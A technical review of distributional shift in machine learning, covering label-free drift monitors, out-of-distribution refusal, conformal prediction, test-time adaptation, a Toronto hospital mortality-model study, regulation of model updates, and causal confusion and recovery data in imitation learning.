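Concept shift causes the opposite error, in which accuracy falls without triggering an alarm. After the change in German tenancy law, for example, tenants could ask a language model the same questions as before, and a fixed model would give the same, now outdated, answers. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a worked example in which even monitoring each feature's contribution to the predictions fails to detect the shift.

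A few labels can help with both problems. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, and checking the model's accuracy on those. This took 0.1% to 1% of the labels needed for the whole sample. It would not reliably reveal a concept shift, though, because the affected cases may look ordinary. To detect one, developers need labels for a random sample of recent cases.

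Repeated testing also causes false alarms. A monitor that tests every day with a cutoff of 0.05 will raise about 18 a year even if nothing changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a sequential test that limits the probability of a false alarm while tracking the model's estimated error instead of its inputs. A monitor that compares each week with the week before may also never detect a slow drift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) avoids this by comparing recent scores with a fixed reference from before deployment.

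### Monitors that look for harm

Some newer monitors, which also need no labels, try to raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model less accurate. They rely on the fact that models that agree on familiar data often disagree on data where they make more errors. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced D3M, a monitor based on this idea. D3M draws many slightly different versions of the model's last layer, all plausible given the training data, and finds the one that disagrees most often with the deployed model on a new batch. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is higher than on nearly all batches of old data.

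With batches of 50 cases, D3M detected the change of hospital in Camelyon17 99% of the time and the change from CIFAR-10 to its re-collected version 74% of the time. A test on the model's predicted probabilities detected the same changes 87% and 12% of the time. D3M was less reliable on heart-disease data from different hospitals, where its detection rate averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

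Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative comparison in *When to Trust a PFN*. They tested their own monitor, CALD, and 15 others on 14 real or realistic shifts. The models were tabular foundation models, which take a table of labelled examples as input and predict the labels of new rows without further training. CALD briefly trains part of the network to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while staying accurate on some labelled old cases. These aims conflict when the new cases resemble the old ones, so an unusually low final error on the old cases suggests that the new ones are very different and triggers an alarm.

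The study counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, as seven of the 14 shifts did. The table averages the published rates over the harmful shifts and over the harmless ones, with each monitor set to raise false alarms on 5% of unshifted batches.

| Monitor | Raised an alarm on harmful shifts | Stayed silent on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance (distance from the training data) | 65% | 61% |
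| Model's highest predicted probability | 95% | 45% |
| CALD with the network TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with the network TabICL | 95% | 57% |

MMD did well on harmful shifts mainly because it raised an alarm for almost any shift. On one dataset of individual incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 older monitors raised an alarm every time. CALD raised no alarm there, but it nearly always raised a false alarm on two other harmless shifts.

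With TabICL, CALD outperformed checking the model's confidence by 12 points on harmless shifts but had no advantage on harmful ones. Even this result may be too favorable, because the researchers chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset using data from the shift it was supposed to detect, though they report that a fixed rate gives similar detection on average. They say that concept shift and pure label shift are outside the method's scope.

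### Refusing single inputs

All of these monitors evaluate batches of inputs. A system that reads scans or drives a car may also need a check on whether its answer to each input is reliable. Out-of-distribution detection scores how unfamiliar each input is, and the system abstains when the score passes a cutoff, usually handing the case to a person. The simplest score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, uses the model's highest predicted probability. Others measure the distance from the input's features to those of the training examples.

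Shift is much harder to detect from a single input than from a batch. Suppose a shift lowers the model's confidence by an average of 0.3 standard deviations. In a batch of 128 cases, the size the CALD study used, the z-score of the average is 0.3 × √128, or 3.4. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the shift 96% of the time with that batch, but only 9% of the time with a single case. High detection rates on batches therefore do not show that a system can pick out the individual inputs it will get wrong.

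Unfamiliar inputs may also be rare. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them while refusing 5% of the familiar ones, it refuses 95 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones. More than four in five of these 590 refusals are unnecessary, but someone has to deal with them all. When a shift makes many inputs unfamiliar at once, the people handling refusals may be overwhelmed, as Waymo's remote workers were during the San Francisco power cut.

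A classifier's confidence is unreliable far from its training data. In a logistic regression, the log-odds grow in proportion to the distance from the decision boundary. An input with log-odds of 2 gets a probability of 88%, and one ten times as far from the boundary gets more than 99.9999%, even if it resembles nothing in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that networks built from the common ReLU units have the same problem.

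Estimating how probable an input is under the training distribution does not always reveal a shift. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that generative models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own. House-number photographs are smoother and simpler, which tends to make them easy for such models to predict.

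A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its engineers intend it to be safe. Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside that domain from inputs inside it that have few similar training examples, such as a rare traffic sign. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that was well represented in its training data. A detector that measures only distance from the training data would miss this last problem, because the input resembles that data.

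Theorists have designed learners that can refuse inputs and still have guarantees, but those guarantees depend on assumptions about the source distribution that photographs and patient records are unlikely to meet.

### Conformal prediction

A model can give a set of possible answers instead of refusing to answer, with a larger set when it is less sure. Conformal prediction can build these sets from any classifier so that they contain the correct answer at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%. It needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on.

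1. For each calibration example, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, take the 90th smallest score as the cutoff.
3. For a new input, include every label whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives a patient a 55% chance of pneumonia, 30% of heart failure and 15% of a blood clot, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

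The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which meets the target by producing large sets. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label.

The 90% is an average over all inputs, so shift breaks the guarantee. Suppose 90% of calibration images were taken during the day and 10% at night, and the sets contain the right answer for 94.4% of day images and 50% of night images, which averages to 90%. If night images become half of the total, the average falls to 72%, even though the model and the cutoff have not changed.

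In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee with importance weights. Each calibration score counts in proportion to its image's weight, again 0.56 for day images and 5 for night images. The cutoff then rises until the sets cover 90% of the total weight, for instance 98% of day images and 82% of night images.

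A domain classifier can supply the weights. If the classifier is calibrated and was trained on equal numbers of old and new inputs, the weight for an input is c/(1 − c), where c is the classifier's probability that the input is new.

The method also shows when there are too few relevant examples, because it counts the new input's own weight as if its score were infinitely high. Suppose only one of 1,000 calibration images was taken at night, but half of the target images were. Each night image then has a weight of 500, and the calibration images have a total weight of 1,000. A new night image accounts for 500/1,500 of the combined weight, or 33%. With that much weight on an infinite score, no finite cutoff can cover 90%, so the set must include every possible label. Such a set is useless as a diagnosis, but it correctly reflects how little the calibration set reveals about night images.

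Weighting restores the guarantee only under covariate shift and only with accurate weights. If the correct labels for the same inputs have changed, the old scores no longer show how often the sets will be right. When labels arrive soon after each prediction, developers can use a method that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, which makes the sets larger after every miss and slightly smaller after every success. For a 90% target, each increase is nine times as large as each decrease, so the two balance when one set in ten misses. The method works over the long run under any kind of shift, but the sets can miss too often for a while after a sudden change.

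### Adapting the model as inputs arrive

Test-time adaptation changes the model itself, using only unlabelled inputs from the target. The best-known method is TENT (short for "test entropy"), which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2020. It relies on the observation that a network's errors tend to be more common where its predictions are uncertain, and trains the network to be more certain. The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

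H = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where p(y) is the predicted probability of label y. For two labels, H is 0.69 at 50:50, 0.33 at 90:10 and 0 at 100:0. For each new batch, TENT does the following:

1. It normalizes each internal feature of the network with the mean and variance of the current batch, where an ordinary network would use values stored during training. If fog has made every image paler, this removes much of the difference.
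2. It computes the predictions and their average entropy.
3. It takes one gradient step to lower that entropy, changing only the scale and offset that the network applies to each normalized feature. All other parameters stay fixed.
4. It keeps these changes and goes on to the next batch.

On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, TENT reduced a ResNet-50's average error from about 60% to 44%. Most of the improvement came from normalizing with the current batch, which by itself reduced the error to about 50%.

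The entropy of a prediction doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. With two labels, if the network gives one of them probability p and log-odds z, the slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z × p(1 − p). Lowering the entropy therefore pushes z further from zero, toward the label the network already favours. If that label is wrong, the network's confidence in it can rise from 60% to 90%. Because the network uses the same parameters for all inputs, the change can also push other predictions toward the same label. The network can reach the lowest possible entropy by giving every input the same label with complete certainty, which is what happens when TENT collapses.

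Niu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, linked such failures to small batches, batches with very uneven class proportions, and mixtures of several kinds of shift. Small batches give noisy means and variances. If every scan in a batch from a cancer clinic shows a tumor, the normalization may remove the features the tumors share. Their method ignores the least certain inputs, which give the noisiest gradients, and resets the model when it detects signs of collapse.

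Adaptation can also make a model worse without causing it to collapse. Nguyen and colleagues tested a tabular model trained to handle gradual changes in the data. Every harmful shift in their benchmark remained harmful, and the model did worse than the ordinary version on three of the 14 datasets. They suggest running a monitor alongside any adaptive method, partly to detect when the adaptation itself is causing the problem.

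### The Toronto study

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, combined monitoring with updates on records from general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. The paper describes 143,049 patients, but the patient table in a 2023 preprint, *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*, shows that this is the number of hospital stays. About 10% of stays ended in death. Each day, a neural network used 91 inputs, such as laboratory tests and imaging reports, to predict whether a patient would die in the hospital within two weeks.

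The monitor applied MMD to the network's predictions and needed no labels. It detected a shift when a model trained at community hospitals was moved to academic ones, but not when a model trained at academic hospitals was moved to community ones. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. After these changes, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a third test.

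Whether a shift was detected during COVID-19 depended on the time window. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data revealed no shift, but a 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which studied chest X-rays as COVID-19 emerged, found that detection also depended heavily on sample size and on the patients' features.

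To test updating, Subasri and colleagues simulated deployment from March 2019 to August 2020. One copy of the model stayed fixed, and others received more training either at regular intervals or whenever the monitor detected a shift. Updates triggered by a shift worked better than regular ones. The best settings were 60 days of recent data, tests on 1,000 hospital stays at a time and a p-value cutoff of 0.01. Training too long on the recent data made the model worse because it overfitted and lost what it had learned earlier.

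The paper reports that triggered updating raised AUROC by 0.44 over the fixed model during the pandemic, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a p-value of 0.007. That gain is implausibly large. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the fixed model could have scored at most 0.56, which is close to chance. In the same paper, the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on five groups of diagnoses. If the updated model reached 0.87, the fixed one would have scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. A misplaced decimal point is one possible explanation. The p-value comes from a test that compares only ranks, so it supports the claim that the updated model did better, but not any particular size of gain.

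Other evidence suggests a smaller gain. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the same kind of prediction, death within 14 days among general medicine patients, and found that a model trained on pre-2018 data lost little or no accuracy in later years. They do not name their dataset, but two of them also worked on the Toronto study.

The comparison with regular updates may overstate the benefit of triggered updates. The team tried many settings for the triggered updates and doesn't describe a separate period for choosing among them, so the chosen settings may partly fit chance features of those 18 months. Triggered updates could also use up to 270 days of data, while regular updates ran every 7 to 60 days, so some of the advantage of triggered updates may come from the amount of training data rather than better timing.

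### When and how to update

Recalibration is the smallest update. A developer fits the line that defines the calibration slope to recent labelled cases and uses it to correct later predictions. This requires estimating only an intercept and a slope, so it needs few labels and is unlikely to introduce new faults. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a nine-year study of kidney-injury models that continued to rank patients well while their predicted risks became inaccurate, which is the problem recalibration fixes. But recalibration with a positive slope doesn't change the order of the patients, so it cannot reverse a fall in AUROC.

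Retraining can also repair the ranking. Retraining on a schedule doesn't depend on a detector, so it also responds to concept shift once the new outcomes are in the data. But the schedule is unrelated to when changes happen, so a model retrained every January may run for eleven months with a fault that appeared in February. With very frequent retraining, each new version learns from a small, noisy sample and may forget rare diseases that were absent from it. Guan, Bates and Zhou describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which models that predicted deaths remained effective for more than a year, so monthly retraining would have brought little benefit there.

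Triggered retraining responds sooner to changes that the detector can pick up, and avoids updates when nothing has changed. But a harmless shift can trigger an unnecessary update, and the detector may miss a concept shift. Right after a sudden change, there may also be few labelled cases to learn from. In Toronto, the developers would have had to wait two weeks to learn whether a patient had died within the period covered by the model's prediction.

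The right response to an alarm may also be to fix the input data rather than retrain the model. After the Boston hospital changed its diagnosis codes, retraining would only have taught the model to predict without the diagnoses, while translating the codes would have restored them. Missing or delayed inputs, which accompanied the loss of calibration in Kopanitsa's four hospital systems, are likewise a reason to check the data supply first.

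Every kind of update can go wrong if the model has influenced the outcomes it learns from. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40% of a group of patients will go into shock without treatment. The ward treats every group with a predicted risk above 30%, and treatment prevents half the cases, so the recorded rate is 20%. A model retrained on these records predicts 20%, and the ward stops treating the group. The rate returns to 40%, the next version predicts 40%, and treatment starts again. Each version is accurate on its training data, but every second one leads the ward to withhold an effective treatment. Recalibrating on the same records would have the same effect.

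To avoid this, developers can record who was treated and estimate the risk without treatment, though doctors' reasons for treating one patient and not another make that estimate uncertain. They can also run each new version in the background before release and compare its predictions with the current version's. This would reveal a sudden drop in predicted risk for a group that the ward has been treating successfully. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* argues that hospitals should combine these preventive measures with monitoring and repair, since each has different strengths and limitations.

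### What regulators require

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring their devices after sale, collect data on how each device performs throughout its life and correct problems they find. It does not prescribe any test for distributional shift. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* tried such tests on 186,266 retinal photographs and concluded that they could detect clinically relevant shifts. It recommended trying the tests on past shifts from a deployed product before relying on them.

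The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, adds a duty to monitor high-risk systems, including many medical devices. It doesn't require a new assessment when a system that continues to learn changes in ways the developer specified in the original assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices by March 2025. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but these reports are a poor way to detect drift, since a doctor who sees one wrong prediction can't tell that the error rate has doubled. The FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that developers plan to monitor performance after release, and the agency can attach monitoring conditions to a particular device. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for making proper statistical monitoring the norm.

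General standards for managing AI risk, such as those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization, also call for ongoing monitoring. *TRIAGE* (2026), which draws on them, recommends tracking predicted risks and input statistics separately for different patient groups while labels are missing, because a stable average can hide a decline in one group.

US rules on updates are more specific. Subasri and colleagues wrote that the rules did not clearly define what developers may change in a continually updated system after it is authorized. But a December 2022 law allows the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. According to the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes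 without a new application if each version passes the tests in the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

A commercial version of the Toronto model could use such a plan to retrain when its monitor detects a shift. The manufacturer would have to specify the cutoff, the data and the acceptance tests in advance. These tests would need labelled outcomes, although the trigger for retraining does not.

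## Textbooks and surveys, and their counterparts in imitation learning

Readers who know distributional shift from imitation learning will find the general problem spread over several literatures, which often use different names for the same idea. The oldest of the standard works comes from statistics. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Hidetoshi Shimodaira considered samples in which inputs occur at different frequencies than in the population, and derived the importance weight q(x)/p(x). The paper proves that, for large samples, these weights give the best predictions when no setting of the model's parameters matches the true relation between input and output. When some setting does match, equal weights are better because unequal ones only add noise. For samples of moderate size, Shimodaira raised the weight to a power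 between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a night image with a weight of 5 would instead have a weight of about 2.2.

The paper assumes that P(y|x) stays the same and that the statistician knows both input distributions. Its most dated part is its examples, which are polynomials with a few parameters. Byrd and Lipton's networks could fit every training example, so importance weights had little lasting effect on them.

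*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, brought this work to computer scientists. Amos Storkey's chapter sorts shifts by their causes and is still a good place to start. Much of the book is about estimating weights under covariate shift, which requires the source to overlap with the target. The book predates deep learning and so has little on features learned by a network, but *General Machine Learning* (2026) still cites it as part of the field's "canonical lineage".

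The usual guide for data that arrive in a stream is *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (2014) by João Gama and colleagues. It covers ways to detect change and forget old data, and mostly assumes that the correct output arrives soon after each prediction. One well-known detector tracks a model's error rate p after n examples and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It records p and s when p + s is lowest, and signals drift when p + s later exceeds the recorded p by three times the recorded s. If the recorded p is 10% after 1,000 examples, s is 0.95 percentage points and the detector signals drift when p + s reaches about 12.8%. A bank that must wait years to learn which loans default can't use such a detector. Many of the survey's methods also update the model with each new example, which is rarely practical for a large pretrained network.

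*A survey on domain adaptation theory* is a shortened version of a book and leaves out the proofs. It assumes that the task is the same in both domains, with many labels in the source and few or none in the target. Of the 24 learning bounds in its table, 16 contain a term that developers can't estimate, like λ in the 2010 bound. The survey predates most of the work on learners that may refuse. Chen and Xia also complain that existing theory gives each input a single fixed label, which rules out noise. That criticism applies only to particular theorems, since the survey defines error as an average over pairs of inputs and outputs, which allows for noisy labels.

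*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, did much to establish distributional shift as a safety problem. Its running example is a cleaning robot that learns habits in an office that would be dangerous on a factory floor. The authors wanted systems that either cope with a new environment or recognize that they can't. Their examples predate large language models, and they treated shift and reward hacking (getting a high reward in an unintended way) as separate problems. Later work on reward models showed that the two can be closely connected.

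### What recent surveys can establish

The newer surveys cover different parts of the field. Tamang and colleagues review methods for changed inputs and for new classes, and argue that a model should handle both. Hodge and colleagues explain where detectors of unfamiliar inputs fit into a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. Ye and colleagues classify methods and datasets for spurious features. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) has a chapter on shift in large pretrained models.

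Surveys like these are good evidence of what researchers agree on, which terms they use and which problems they have neglected, but not of which method is best. Tamang and colleagues' performance charts use the highest figure from each method's original paper, without rerunning the experiments. The charts therefore mix differences between methods with differences in networks and tuning, which is the problem DomainBed was built to avoid.

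A survey of papers cannot show how often shift harms systems in use, because researchers write about shifts that they can measure or that caused a notable failure. A hospital has little reason to publish a report that its model works as expected, and a company may prefer not to disclose that its model failed.

### Conflicting terms

"Label shift" causes the most trouble. In the standard definition, P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for it. But *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) holds P(y|x) fixed instead. Since

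P(y) = Σₓ P(x)P(y|x),

the classes can then change in frequency only if the inputs do, so this "label shift" is really covariate shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, holds P(x) fixed. By the same equation P(y|x) must then have changed, which makes it concept shift.

A developer using a definition that fixes P(y|x) would have no reason to correct the medical test's probabilities for the lower prevalence outside the clinic.

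Authors also disagree about what to call the appearance of new classes. Tamang and colleagues call a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs an example of concept or semantic shift, while *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* calls it covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a new class, though they define label shift formally in the standard way. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses "semantic shift" for any change in label frequencies and relates it to the detection of unseen classes. Reweighting can't help with the fox, because the source data contain no foxes.

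The 2014 survey uses "concept drift" for any change over time in the joint distribution. It calls a change in P(y|x) "real" drift and a change in P(x) alone "virtual" drift, so a detector of "concept drift" may respond only to changes in the inputs. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* instead treats the term as a synonym for concept shift. The safest way to compare two papers is to check which probabilities each one holds fixed.

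### Ideas that correspond

| Imitation learning | General problem | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | Feedback from a model's outputs | The expert's choice in a given state stays the same, but a prediction about a person can change the correct output |
| DAgger | Retraining on data from use | An expert can label any state, but recorded outcomes depend on earlier decisions and may never arrive |
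| Causal confusion | Spurious features | The imitator's own actions break the misleading correlation, even if nothing else changes |
| Noise added to demonstrations | Data augmentation | Noise leads to new states with new correct actions, while augmentation usually keeps the old label |

Importance weighting also has a counterpart in imitation learning. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) divides imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and has plenty of data, so cloning works. In the hard regime, the learner can't represent the policy and reaches some states the expert never visits, so it needs an expert to label those states, as in DAgger.

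In the middle regime, the learner still can't copy the expert perfectly, but it visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. The extra cost of cloning is then at most TCue, with T, u and e as in the bounds for cloning and DAgger. For T = 100, e = 0.001, u = 1 and C = 5, that is 0.5, compared with 10 in the worst case. Spencer and colleagues propose to reduce it further by running the learner in a simulator to see which states it visits, then correcting for the difference from the recorded demonstrations. This correction has to be repeated whenever the policy changes, because the target distribution changes too, unlike the fixed one in Shimodaira's work. Spencer and colleagues also found that simple cloning did very well on the usual benchmarks, all of which belong to the easy regime.

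### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of causal confusion, where an imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions but doesn't cause them. A car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on video that includes the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so such a policy doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

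The expert's previous action is a similar cue. Suppose a driver brakes for one stretch of 10 steps in every 100. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only when the braking starts and stops, so it is 98% accurate on held-out driving. If it takes over a car that isn't braking, it never brakes, because the last action it repeats is now its own.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations of the video game Pong, except that in one version a number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. The network that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out demonstrations, but scored lower when it played the game. They cite a similar result from simulated driving, where information about the car's recent path improved predictions but raised the average number of interventions from 1.3 to 2.9.

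One remedy was to train a single network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off, try out different subsets on the task, and keep the one that earned the most reward. On two simple control tasks, this took only tens of attempts. The method requires inputs that separate into distinct factors and a setting where trying out a bad policy is safe.

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation and attribute the failure to covariate shift made worse by feedback. In these experiments the learner observes every relevant variable, so no hidden variable confounds the data. With unlimited data covering every state, and a learner able to represent the expert's policy, cloning would learn the right rule. Both sides agree that the learner relies on a cue that stops working once the learner is in control, so they mainly disagree about whether better coverage would be enough to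 fix the problem.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a case where they say more data would not help. A small network learns from a human operator's interventions how to correct a large robot model. Its training target is the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the network also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel it out and learn the operator's whole behavior from scratch, which is far too hard for a small network. Guo and colleagues removed the input. With two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%. Their proof assumes a network that can represent any function of its inputs, but such a network might still work out the large model's action from the camera images. The fix may therefore depend on the correcting network being small.

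Imitation learning sometimes has exactly the same problem with spurious features that classifiers have. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) kept six irrelevant cubes in the same places throughout training and varied their positions in the test. But a classifier that relies on green pastures to recognize cows keeps working while cows stay in pastures, whereas a policy that copies the last action can fail even on the road where the driver trained it, because the last action is now the policy's own instead of the driver's.

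### Noise in the demonstrations

Noise injection gives the learner examples of recovery without putting it in control. While the expert steers, software adds small random errors to the robot's movements. These push the robot off course, and the expert's corrections become training data. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, choose the noise to resemble the learner's own mistakes:

1. They collect some demonstrations and train a policy on them.
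2. They compare the policy's actions with the expert's and compute the covariance of the differences, Σ = average of (policy's action − expert's action)(policy's action − expert's action)ᵀ. If the policy errs more sideways than forwards, so will the noise.
3. They scale Σ to the error they expect from the final policy, collect more demonstrations with noise of that size, and train on all the data.

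In Laskey and colleagues' main experiment with people, a Toyota robot had to push boxes and bottles aside to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Four people each gave 10 demonstrations without noise, then 30 more under each of three conditions. Policies trained without noise succeeded 49% of the time, those trained with noise 79%, and those trained with double the noise variance 72%. The researchers suggest this last level may have been too high for the human supervisors, although a seven-point difference is small for an experiment with four people.

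The method offers no improvement if the robot can copy the expert perfectly and has enough data. It also assumes that the noise doesn't impair the expert's own decisions. Its advantage over DAgger is that the expert keeps control of the robot during data collection. On a simulated humanoid, noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the expert.

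Data augmentation also widens the training data. Recoloring an image of a 7 leaves its label correct, but shifting a driving camera's image to simulate drift changes the correct action. If the car appears to have drifted right, it needs to steer left, so keeping the recorded steering would teach the wrong action. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found that changes in lighting hardly affected a robot policy, probably because its training had included altered images, while changes in the arm's starting position reduced its success.

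Researchers are still studying recovery data. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) uses perturbations to train recovery. *CARE* (2026) instead models the states in which real attempts fail and collects corrections from similar states, which raised success by an average of 14.5 points in simulation and 15.9 on real robots. In DART's earlier simulations, noise of equal size in every direction did not perform well, which suggested that the kind of noise matters.

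### Both kinds of shift in one robot

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026), a single change to the camera image causes both versions of the problem. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that turns images and a written instruction into robot actions. Mahato and Ren ran it on 100 simulated episodes, then repeated them from the same starting states with a black rectangle over part of every image. The success rate fell from 57% to 17%.

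At the first step, only the image differs, which is an ordinary covariate shift imposed from outside. The policy then acts differently, which moves the arm and the objects into states they would not otherwise have reached. The study doesn't divide the 40-point loss between these two causes. Removing the rectangle partway through could separate them, because the image was the main cause if the policy then recovered, and the states it had reached were the main cause if it kept failing.

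The stage at which a robot fails is a weaker clue. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), turning the camera and blurring the image each lowered success by 18.8 points. The first stage of the task accounted for 19% of the new failures with the turned camera and 36% with the blur. With 80 episodes per condition, this difference could be due to chance. Also, the first unfinished stage is not always where the problem began.

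*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested recovery more directly by disturbing robots mid-task, for instance by moving the target. For four of five policies, returning the arm to its earlier pose changed the success rate by at most 2.5 points, while pausing raised it by 19 to 28 points. The fifth policy did worse with either intervention. The arm's position therefore seems to explain little of the drop in success for most of these policies. But the disturbances were imposed from outside, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to undo, for example if it has knocked an object over.

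The right remedy also depends on the cause. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a loose camera mount needs tightening and recalibration, while repeated failure on a new kind of bottle cap may call for more demonstrations. Retraining after every deviation could teach the model to compensate for a machine that is wearing out.
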